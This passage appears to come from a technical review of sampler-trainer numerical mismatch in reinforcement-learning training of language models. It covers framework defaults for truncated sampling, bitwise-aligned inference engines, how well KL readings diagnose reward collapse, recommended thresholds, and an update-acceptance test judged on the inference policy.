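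Longer runs of the 2B model separated the methods more clearly. When sampling was truncated without correction and long responses counted as failures, held-out accuracy fell from 46% to zero within 50 steps. Setting the average reward per token to zero only delayed the rise in entropy. With renormalisation, accuracy reached 69% after 100 steps. The three uncorrected runs in which the trainer left long responses out of the loss didn't collapse. They ended with accuracy between 61% and 69%, though with very low entropy.

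### Framework defaults in October 2026

The same preprint's survey covers 19 trainers, based on their source code up to October 2026. Twelve sample by default at temperature 1 with top-p and top-k off. Thirteen divide the trainer's logits by the sampling temperature, five don't, and the survey couldn't determine the answer for tinker-cookbook. The five are Megatron-LM, ROLL, torchforge, OpenPipe ART and Atropos. Support for truncation varies more:

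| What the trainer does about truncation | Trainers |
|---|---|
| Replays the mask automatically | TRL's AsyncGRPOTrainer, prime-rl, slime (top-p only) |
| Recomputes the kept set automatically | NeMo RL (but not for min-p) |
| Offers a correction that is off by default | SkyRL (mask replay), Unsloth (recomputed set), verl (score centering) |
| Rejects truncated sampling | torchtitan |
| Has no correction | TRL's GRPOTrainer, OpenRLHF, open-instruct, Megatron-LM, ROLL, AReaL, torchforge, tinker-cookbook, OpenPipe ART, Atropos, rLLM |

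A user who sets top-p to 0.95 therefore gets mask replay in TRL's AsyncGRPOTrainer but no correction in its GRPOTrainer.

These defaults change quickly. TRL merged its correction on October 16, 2026, and torchtitan began rejecting top-p below 1 on October 4. Some older releases truncated by default or in their example recipes. The survey is based on reading the code without running it, so the test with identical policies is still the best way to check an installed version. The survey doesn't cover whether each correction applies to the reference policy, so that needs a separate check.

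### Bitwise alignment

Bitwise alignment removes the rounding differences that these settings leave, by making the engine and trainer add the same numbers in the same order and at the same precision. The sampler–trainer KL is then exactly zero when both use the same weights and report the same kind of log-probability. Any other reading under those conditions points to a fault, so nobody has to decide how much mismatch is normal. If the engine runs on older weights, the remaining KL comes only from that lag.

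Once the sampler and the trainer agree, a pipeline can take the policy's log-probabilities from the inference engine without adding a rounding offset to the KL to the reference model. The reference model must also use the same kernels and number formats, or the KL reading will be slightly non-zero even when the two models are identical.

Bitwise alignment doesn't correct for sampling settings, and raw log-probabilities from an aligned engine still hide the effects of temperature and truncation.

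An early open-source demonstration, vLLM's *No More Train-Inference Mismatch*, paired the vLLM engine with the TorchTitan trainer. The developers checked every kernel call in the forward pass, imported vLLM's operations into the trainer and wrote the matching gradient code. They then trained Qwen3-1.7B on GSM8K. The KL was 0.0 throughout, and over 100 steps the reward rose faster and ended higher than in a run with mismatched kernels. The aligned run was 2.4 times slower. It also relied on two copies of the model code, so a small change to either could break the match.

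That demonstration ran on a single machine. Larger jobs often split each matrix across several GPUs in the engine but not in the trainer, which changes the order of addition even with batch-invariant kernels. Zhang, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *Deterministic Inference across Tensor Parallel Sizes That Eliminates Training-Inference Mismatch*, solve this by fixing the order in advance as a binary tree. With eight partial sums, for example, the kernels always add 1 to 2, 3 to 4, 5 to 6 and 7 to 8, then combine those results in pairs. The rounding is the same whether one GPU does all of these additions or two GPUs each do half the tree and then combine their totals, because the order doesn't change.

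To test this, they ran Qwen3-8B with 12 combinations of batch size and GPU count, using fixed random seeds. On competition mathematics problems, ordinary BF16 inference produced 12 different outputs per prompt on average. Batch-invariant kernels reduced that to 7.9, and adding the tree-based kernels reduced it to one. The KL between vLLM on four GPUs and an unsplit FSDP model was zero. The complete method increased inference time by 22% to 63%.

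Zhang and colleagues also trained Qwen3-1.7B on GSM8K. Accuracy reached 0.73 with the tree-based kernels, 0.68 with batch-invariant kernels alone and 0.60 with neither.

*IsoExec* (Jiang, August 2026), a report from the SkyRL team, extends the approach to mixture-of-experts models and more ways of dividing work across GPUs. It uses a single model definition for vLLM and Megatron, along with an "execution contract" that lists every choice affecting rounding, such as the kernel, the number format and the order of addition. Each program installs the listed kernels and computes a digest of the contract, a short code that changes if any entry changes. If the digests match, both programs are following the same contract, so an accidental change to one program shows up before training starts. This addresses the maintenance problem in the earlier demonstration.

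Matching kernels isn't enough for some newer models, because their linear-attention layers process text in chunks during training but one token at a time during generation. The two algorithms are mathematically equivalent but round differently, and the outputs of one such layer differed by as much as 0.25. Using the token-by-token method in training too would remove the difference, but it made the trainer's pass through the layer 4.4 times slower. IsoExec first computes the state at each chunk boundary, then runs the token-by-token method on all the chunks in parallel. That pass takes 1.4 times as long as the original.

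For Qwen3.5-35B-A3B on eight GPUs, a full training step took 1,225 seconds without IsoExec and 1,534 with it, 25% longer. IsoExec made the difference between the sampler's and trainer's log-probabilities much smaller, though it guarantees identical bits only for the operations in the contract. Over 50 steps, Jiang found no meaningful improvement in reward.

This result doesn't contradict the gains in the other two experiments, which used a different model and different software. Fifty steps may also be too few to show a difference, since in the earlier comparison with VeXact, the run with recomputation stayed close to the aligned one for hundreds of steps before it declined. But a team can't assume that alignment will raise reward enough to justify the overhead. Where the overhead is too high for a whole run, a short aligned run is useful for debugging, because a problem that persists with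 zero mismatch must have another cause.

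## What a given reading says about a run

The sampler–trainer KL and the update KL often rise when a run goes wrong, but published runs don't support treating a low value as a sign of health or stopping every run that passes a fixed limit. Reward has fallen while the update KL looked normal, and training has gone well for a while with a sampler–trainer KL of 0.02 nats.

### Runs with and without numerical mismatch

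Thinking Machines Lab trained an 8B Qwen 2.5-VL model on math problems from BigMath, with responses of up to 4,096 tokens. With importance weights, training went smoothly and the sampler–trainer KL stayed around 0.001 nats, with occasional spikes. Without them, reward collapsed partway through, and the loss and the KL both spiked at about the same time, around step 318. A third run with bitwise alignment had a KL of exactly 0 and also trained smoothly.

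The large spike clearly signaled failure, but it came too late to be much of a warning. The weighted run also had spikes and didn't collapse, so an alarm that stopped training at every spike would have ended a good run.

*Diagnosing Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning via a Zero-Mismatch Reference* reports similar comparisons with VeXact, its bitwise-aligned inference engine. The simplest used REINFORCE, an algorithm that takes one gradient step per batch and has no clipping that could hide the effect of a mismatch. The mixture-of-experts model Qwen3-30B-A3B improved at first with vLLM but got worse after step 280. Its training reward fell from 0.574 to 0.255, and its reward on the AIME 2024 competition problems fell from 0.293 to 0.067. With VeXact, the same model kept improving and reached a training reward of 0.753 and an AIME reward of 0.534. The dense model Qwen3-1.7B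 was also less stable with vLLM.

Because only the engine differed, these runs are good evidence that rounding differences alone can cause a collapse. But the vLLM runs didn't correct for the mismatch, so they don't show that a corrected run would collapse too.

### An update KL that missed the decline

The GRPO experiments with VeXact are more worrying for anyone who relies on KL charts. They used Qwen3-1.7B, with responses of up to 8,192 tokens and four gradient steps per batch. Reward stayed at about 0.93 in the VeXact run. In the run with vLLM and recomputation, it fell from about 0.87 to 0.40 over the first 650 steps, partly recovered, then dropped again after step 1,610 and was close to zero by about step 1,665. VeXact also did better in further runs with two other random seeds, another dataset and a Llama 3.2 model.

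The update KL in the recomputation run stayed close to the VeXact baseline for the first 700 steps, so an engineer watching only that chart would have seen nothing wrong while reward fell by half.

With recomputation, the trainer computes both sets of log-probabilities, so the sampler affects which tokens are averaged but not their log-ratios. In the first section's example, where the sampler puts five extra percentage points on the top token, the update KL is exactly zero before the first gradient step, even though the sampler and the policy differ.

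The update KL was low because the optimiser was taking steps of normal size. The problem was the direction of those steps, which KL doesn't measure.

To look at direction, the VeXact experiments separated the tokens by advantage, A, which is positive for responses that scored above the average for their prompt and negative for those below it. If r is the probability ratio in the loss, an unclipped token contributes −rA. Subtracting the constant −A leaves

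C = −(r − 1)A,

which has the same gradient and is zero when r = 1. The researchers computed C twice for the same tokens, once with the trainer's old probability in the denominator of r and once with the engine's. The two versions were identical with VeXact. With vLLM, the engine-based version stayed near zero, but the trainer-based version drifted apart for positive and negative advantages, with a larger upward shift for the negative ones. For a token with A = −1, an upward shift of 0.01 means an average ratio of 1.01.

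Random noise alone should have affected both groups in much the same way. A distortion that depends on the sign of the advantage can push the policy in a consistent direction at every step. The researchers conclude that this bias builds up well before the KL spikes. The KL can't reveal the bias because it is averaged over both groups without regard to reward. Their measurement doesn't show how much of the lost reward came from this bias, but it fits with their finding that truncated importance sampling helps, since that method's weight puts the engine's probability back into the denominator.

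Using the engine's log-probabilities directly, as in bypass mode, also corrects the denominator. The run that did this still degraded, though without a comparably large spike in the loss. The researchers attribute this to the numerator and the gradient, which still come from the trainer. The optimiser can improve the trainer's version of the model in ways that depend on the trainer's rounding errors, and those gains disappear when the engine loads the weights. The tokens that moved the wrong way in the GSM8K bypass run described earlier support this explanation.

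### Similar readings, different outcomes

Fireworks, a company that sells model training and serving, gives an example with a higher KL. It trained GLM 5.2, a mixture-of-experts model, on Countdown, a task where the model must write an arithmetic expression that equals a target number. Without the company's numerical software, the sampler–trainer KL was about 0.013 nats, and importance sampling and clipping discarded about 45% of the tokens in each batch. Around step 20, the reward fell from about 0.9 to under 0.2. With the software, the KL was zero, the trainer discarded no tokens and the reward stayed high.

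This is a vendor's comparison of its own product, and the announcement describes only one run of each kind. The filter also seems to have been unusually strict, since it discarded 45% of tokens. A KL of 0.013 corresponds to a typical log-probability difference of 0.16. If the differences were normally distributed, the filter would have to reject every probability ratio outside roughly 0.89 to 1.13 to discard that many. Real differences are more concentrated near zero, so the range would have to be even narrower, unless the filter rejected whole responses. Losing almost half the data could itself have contributed to the collapse.

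Li and colleagues also trained on Countdown, using Qwen3-0.6B and an engine that ran in 8-bit floating point (FP8). Their numerical mismatch was higher than Fireworks' and stayed at about 0.02 nats per token for all 40 steps. On-policy training raised accuracy from 8.2% to 46.5%. The FP8 runs also reached 46.5% with score centering, but only 43.2% with capped importance weights and 26.4% without correction.

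| Run | KL from sampler to policy (nats per token) | Correction | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thinking Machines Lab, 8B model | About 0.001 | Importance weights | Stable |
| Fireworks, GLM 5.2 | About 0.013 | Importance sampling and clipping | Collapse near step 20 |
| Li and colleagues, 0.6B model, FP8 engine | About 0.02 | Score centering | Same accuracy as on-policy training at step 40 |
| Li and colleagues, 0.6B model, FP8 engine | About 0.02 | None | 26.4% accuracy at step 40, against 46.5% on-policy |
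| Li and colleagues, 1.7B model, old weights in the engine | 0.15 at step 11, then rising | Capped importance weights | 0.5% accuracy at step 40, against 57.6% on-policy |

The models and training settings differ too much for the table to show how outcomes change with KL. But the third and fourth rows have the same model, task and KL, and their outcomes are far apart, so the correction mattered more than the KL reading.

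These runs show that a corrected mismatch can be harmless for 40 steps. IsoExec's 50-step comparison supports this, since near-alignment brought no meaningful gain in reward. Both are weak evidence about longer runs, because the mixture-of-experts model in the VeXact experiments began to decline only after step 280.

The source of the mismatch also matters. The FP8 mismatch summed to 8.9 nats over a long response, but after score centering, the remaining gradient bias was no larger than ordinary gradient noise. When the engine instead kept its original weights, the sum grew by about 0.7 nats per step, and training with score centering began to go off course near step 12, when the sum was roughly as large as in the FP8 case.

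Li and colleagues attribute the difference to feedback. Rounding errors don't depend on the updates, but a lag in the weights introduces a bias that changes the next update, which can increase the lag further. A steady reading is therefore less worrying than a rising one of the same size, though the VeXact results show that a steady reading doesn't prove a run is safe.

### Averages, extreme tokens and length

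NVIDIA's *An In-depth Walkthrough of GRPO in NeMo RL* describes a rare token with a log-probability of about −5 in vLLM and −15 in the trainer. Its k3 is about 9, which would add only 0.00009 nats to the mean of a 100,000-token batch if all the other tokens matched.

NeMo RL also logs k3 with the two distributions swapped, and the same token then scores about 22,015, which adds 0.22 to the mean. NVIDIA describes this second metric as the KL from trainer to engine, but it isn't one when the tokens come from the engine. By the identity for k3, its mean is

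E_μ[μ/π] − 1 − KL(μ‖π),

which is the χ² divergence from engine to trainer minus the KL. It is close to the KL when all the differences are small, and it is a sensitive alarm for tokens that the trainer considers nearly impossible.

Such tokens may matter out of proportion to their number. *LongCat-Next* counts the responses in each batch that contain at least one token whose probability differs by more than 0.4 between the two programs. In these runs, entropy, gradient size and mismatch tended to rise together. Filtering tokens by this difference kept the bad data out of training, whereas earlier fixes had only delayed the rise in entropy by a few steps. Microsoft (2026) saw extreme values appear first in text that followed a tool's output, while aggregate metrics stayed stable. That experiment was deliberately small, so it is more useful for deciding where to look for extreme values than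 for estimating how often this happens.

The share of tokens that a filter rejects isn't a reliable substitute for the KL. Guo, Sun and colleagues (2026) used a filter that ignores any token whose trainer-to-engine probability ratio falls outside a fixed range. As training went on, the filter rejected fewer tokens even though the gap between the trainer and the engine widened. Narrowing the range to 0.4–5.0 made the gap grow sharply.

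A fixed range can treat very different errors alike because they can produce the same ratio. By the log-odds formula in *Rethinking Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning*, a ratio of 1.5 requires a log-odds error of 0.69 if the trainer gives the token a probability of 0.5, but 6.2 if it gives 0.999. The second error is a far more serious numerical fault, but both tokens have the same k1. The paper's method caps the ratio at 1 + λ(1 − p), where p is the trainer's probability and λ is a constant, so the cap is tighter for confident tokens. This method had the highest average accuracy of those compared on three mixture-of-experts models.

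The average can also be taken over the wrong text. In Li and colleagues' experiments, two of three 1.7B models collapsed when a clipped, centered update was the only protection, and the KL on the old sampler's prefixes did not reveal the collapses. The collapsed models wrote answers of about 26 tokens and scored below the starting model. On their own responses, about 90% of the KL to the starting model came from tokens that the starting model gave a probability below 0.001, up from at most 14% before the collapse. Across the saved 1.7B models, this share had a rank correlation of 0.80 with the loss of accuracy, compared with 0.74 for the KL on the sampler's prefixes. The correlation is only modestly higher, but the share also revealed the two collapses.

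Small per-token values also add up, so the same per-token limit allows a larger total mismatch in longer responses. A limit on the total isn't reliable either, because a total of 8.9 nats was harmless with one source of mismatch and coincided with trouble with another.

### Cause and symptom

The VeXact runs show that removing the mismatch can prevent a collapse, but they don't show that a particular collapse began with the rise in KL. *Beyond Precision* reports that the size of the mismatch depends on the model's weights, and that smaller updates suppress it. If so, overly large updates can move the weights to a region where the mismatch is larger, which then makes later updates worse. This could happen even if neither the engine's nor the trainer's rounding behaviour changed during the run.

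Liu, Li and colleagues (2025) also describe a vicious cycle. Their evidence includes four failed runs of Qwen3-14B-Base on a tool-use task, in which the gradient suddenly exploded. Two common explanations are less likely because the runs failed both with one gradient step per batch and with several, and because standard fixes did not help. Liu, Li and colleagues have since revised the post, limiting its claims to the runs that support them and correcting some readings of its figures.

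The KL spike in the Thinking Machines run could be a cause or an effect of the damage to the policy. Rounding error could have damaged the policy until it crashed, or the policy could have been damaged first, which then widened the gap between the two programs' probabilities. A less certain policy also raises the KL without any change in the software, as an earlier section showed. To test these explanations, an engineer can resume training twice from a checkpoint saved before the rise, once with an aligned engine and once with a lower learning rate. If the reward still falls with the aligned engine, rounding mismatch after that checkpoint isn't the cause. If only the lower learning rate helps, the updates were probably too large.

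### Recommended thresholds

Recommended limits for the KL between engine and trainer differ by a factor of 100:

| Source | Recommendation | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| NVIDIA, for NeMo RL | Below 0.001 is acceptable; investigate spikes above it | A typical mismatch of about 0.001, attributed to Liu and colleagues |
| Thinking Machines Lab's *RL Hyperparameters*, for the Tinker training service | Training is stable below 0.01 | The lab's experience |
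| Li's guide to verl | Warn above 0.1 | Sample alert code |

NVIDIA's figure describes a mismatch that researchers commonly see, so it is a reasonable trigger for checking the software. But nobody derived it by finding the level at which training fails, and it would flag some spikes in the stable Thinking Machines run. Tinker's limit of 0.01 would flag the corrected FP8 runs by Li and colleagues, which did well for 40 steps. Applying either limit to the update KL in the VeXact experiments would not help, because that reading stayed normal compared with the aligned run.

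NVIDIA's second rule for its e^|d| metric is that a steep rise past 1–2% during training usually means something is wrong with how the engine receives new weights. Like the 1.05 limit, this rule doesn't correspond to a single KL value.

Thresholds for rejecting data are no better supported. In ms-swift, one sequence-level filter is off by default and users must choose its limit themselves, according to the Swift documentation. The VeXact paper calls such choices largely ad hoc without a mismatch-free run for comparison. It can also be unclear whether a limit applies to a response's total KL or to its mean per token. The paper's formula adds up k3 over a response and rejects the response if the total exceeds 0.001. A 1,000-token response with a KL of only 0.0001 per token would total 0.1, so the limit presumably applies to the mean.

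The best-supported warning level for old weights is an effective sample size below half the batch, rather than a KL value. Li and colleagues found that capped importance weights stopped working on Qwen3-1.7B at step 11, when the effective sample size fell below that level and the KL from sampler to policy was 0.15 nats. If the log-ratios had followed a normal distribution, the effective sample size would have stayed above half the batch until the KL reached 0.35, so a KL limit based on that assumption would have been too lenient. Copying the current weights to the engine whenever the effective sample size fell below half the batch kept the accuracy of their own method, at 51.9%, close to the 57.6% of on-policy training. The rule comes from short runs of small models, and it uses the effective sample size calculated from the weights before capping.

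### Judging an update by the inference policy

Liang, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *The Mirage of Optimizing Training Policies*, argue that the engine's version of the model is the one to judge, because it generates the training data and is also what users get. Let J be the average reward of a policy. If π_k and μ_k are the trainer's and the engine's versions of the model after k updates, the engine's improvement from one update is

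J(μ_{k+1}) − J(μ_k) = [J(μ_{k+1}) − J(π_{k+1})] + [J(π_{k+1}) − J(π_k)] + [J(π_k) − J(μ_k)].

Ordinary training is meant to increase the middle term. The other two are the reward gaps between the trainer and the engine, one after the update and one before it. They cancel if the gap stays the same, however large it is. An update that helps the trainer's policy therefore harms the engine's only if it widens the gap by more than the trainer gains. Liang and colleagues use the term "monotonic inference policy improvement" (MIPI) for steady improvement of μ, the engine's policy.

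Their method first makes an update with truncated importance sampling and loads the new weights into the engine. The engine then answers a set of validation prompts, and the trainer scores the answers. For each answer, ρ is the geometric mean of the trainer-to-engine probability ratios over its tokens, and A is its advantage over other answers to the same prompt. The test statistic is

T = −mean(ρ · A).

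If T falls below a small negative tolerance, the method undoes the update in both programs.

Suppose one answer is correct, with A = +1, and another is wrong, with A = −1. If ρ is 1.02 for the correct answer and 0.98 for the wrong one, T is −0.02. The trainer gives the correct answer a higher probability than the engine does, and the wrong answer a lower one, so some of the apparent improvement may not reach the engine. Swapping the two ratios gives T = +0.02. The mismatch is practically the same size in both cases and would look the same on a k3 chart, but it is a reason to doubt the improvement only in the first case.

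Comparing the engine's average reward before and after each update would be more direct. But with 1,000 answers and 65% accuracy, each average has a standard error of 1.5 percentage points, which is probably larger than the change from a single update.

Liang and colleagues tested the method on mathematics problems with an FP8 engine. Its average accuracy over five benchmarks was 66.7% on Qwen3-4B and 54.0% on Qwen3-1.7B, compared with 64.4% and 50.9% for ordinary GRPO. The new method remained stable in continued training, while GRPO became unstable, as did a method that filters out extreme mismatches and another that lowers the learning rate. On the 4B model, using the acceptance test without the corrected update prevented a collapse but reached only 62.8%, since rejecting bad updates doesn't produce better ones.

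A control run shows that the acceptance test does more than slow training down. The control run rejected 67.0% of updates at random, more than the 53.5% that the acceptance test rejected over the same period, and still collapsed. This is the most direct evidence so far that the direction of a mismatch can predict collapse better than the number or size of the updates.

The test requires extra generation and scoring after every update, and its tolerance needs tuning. Because ρ is a geometric mean, T only approximates the reward gap, and a negative T doesn't prove that the engine's policy got worse. The method also doesn't guarantee steady improvement, and Liang and colleagues haven't tested it on models larger than 4B parameters.
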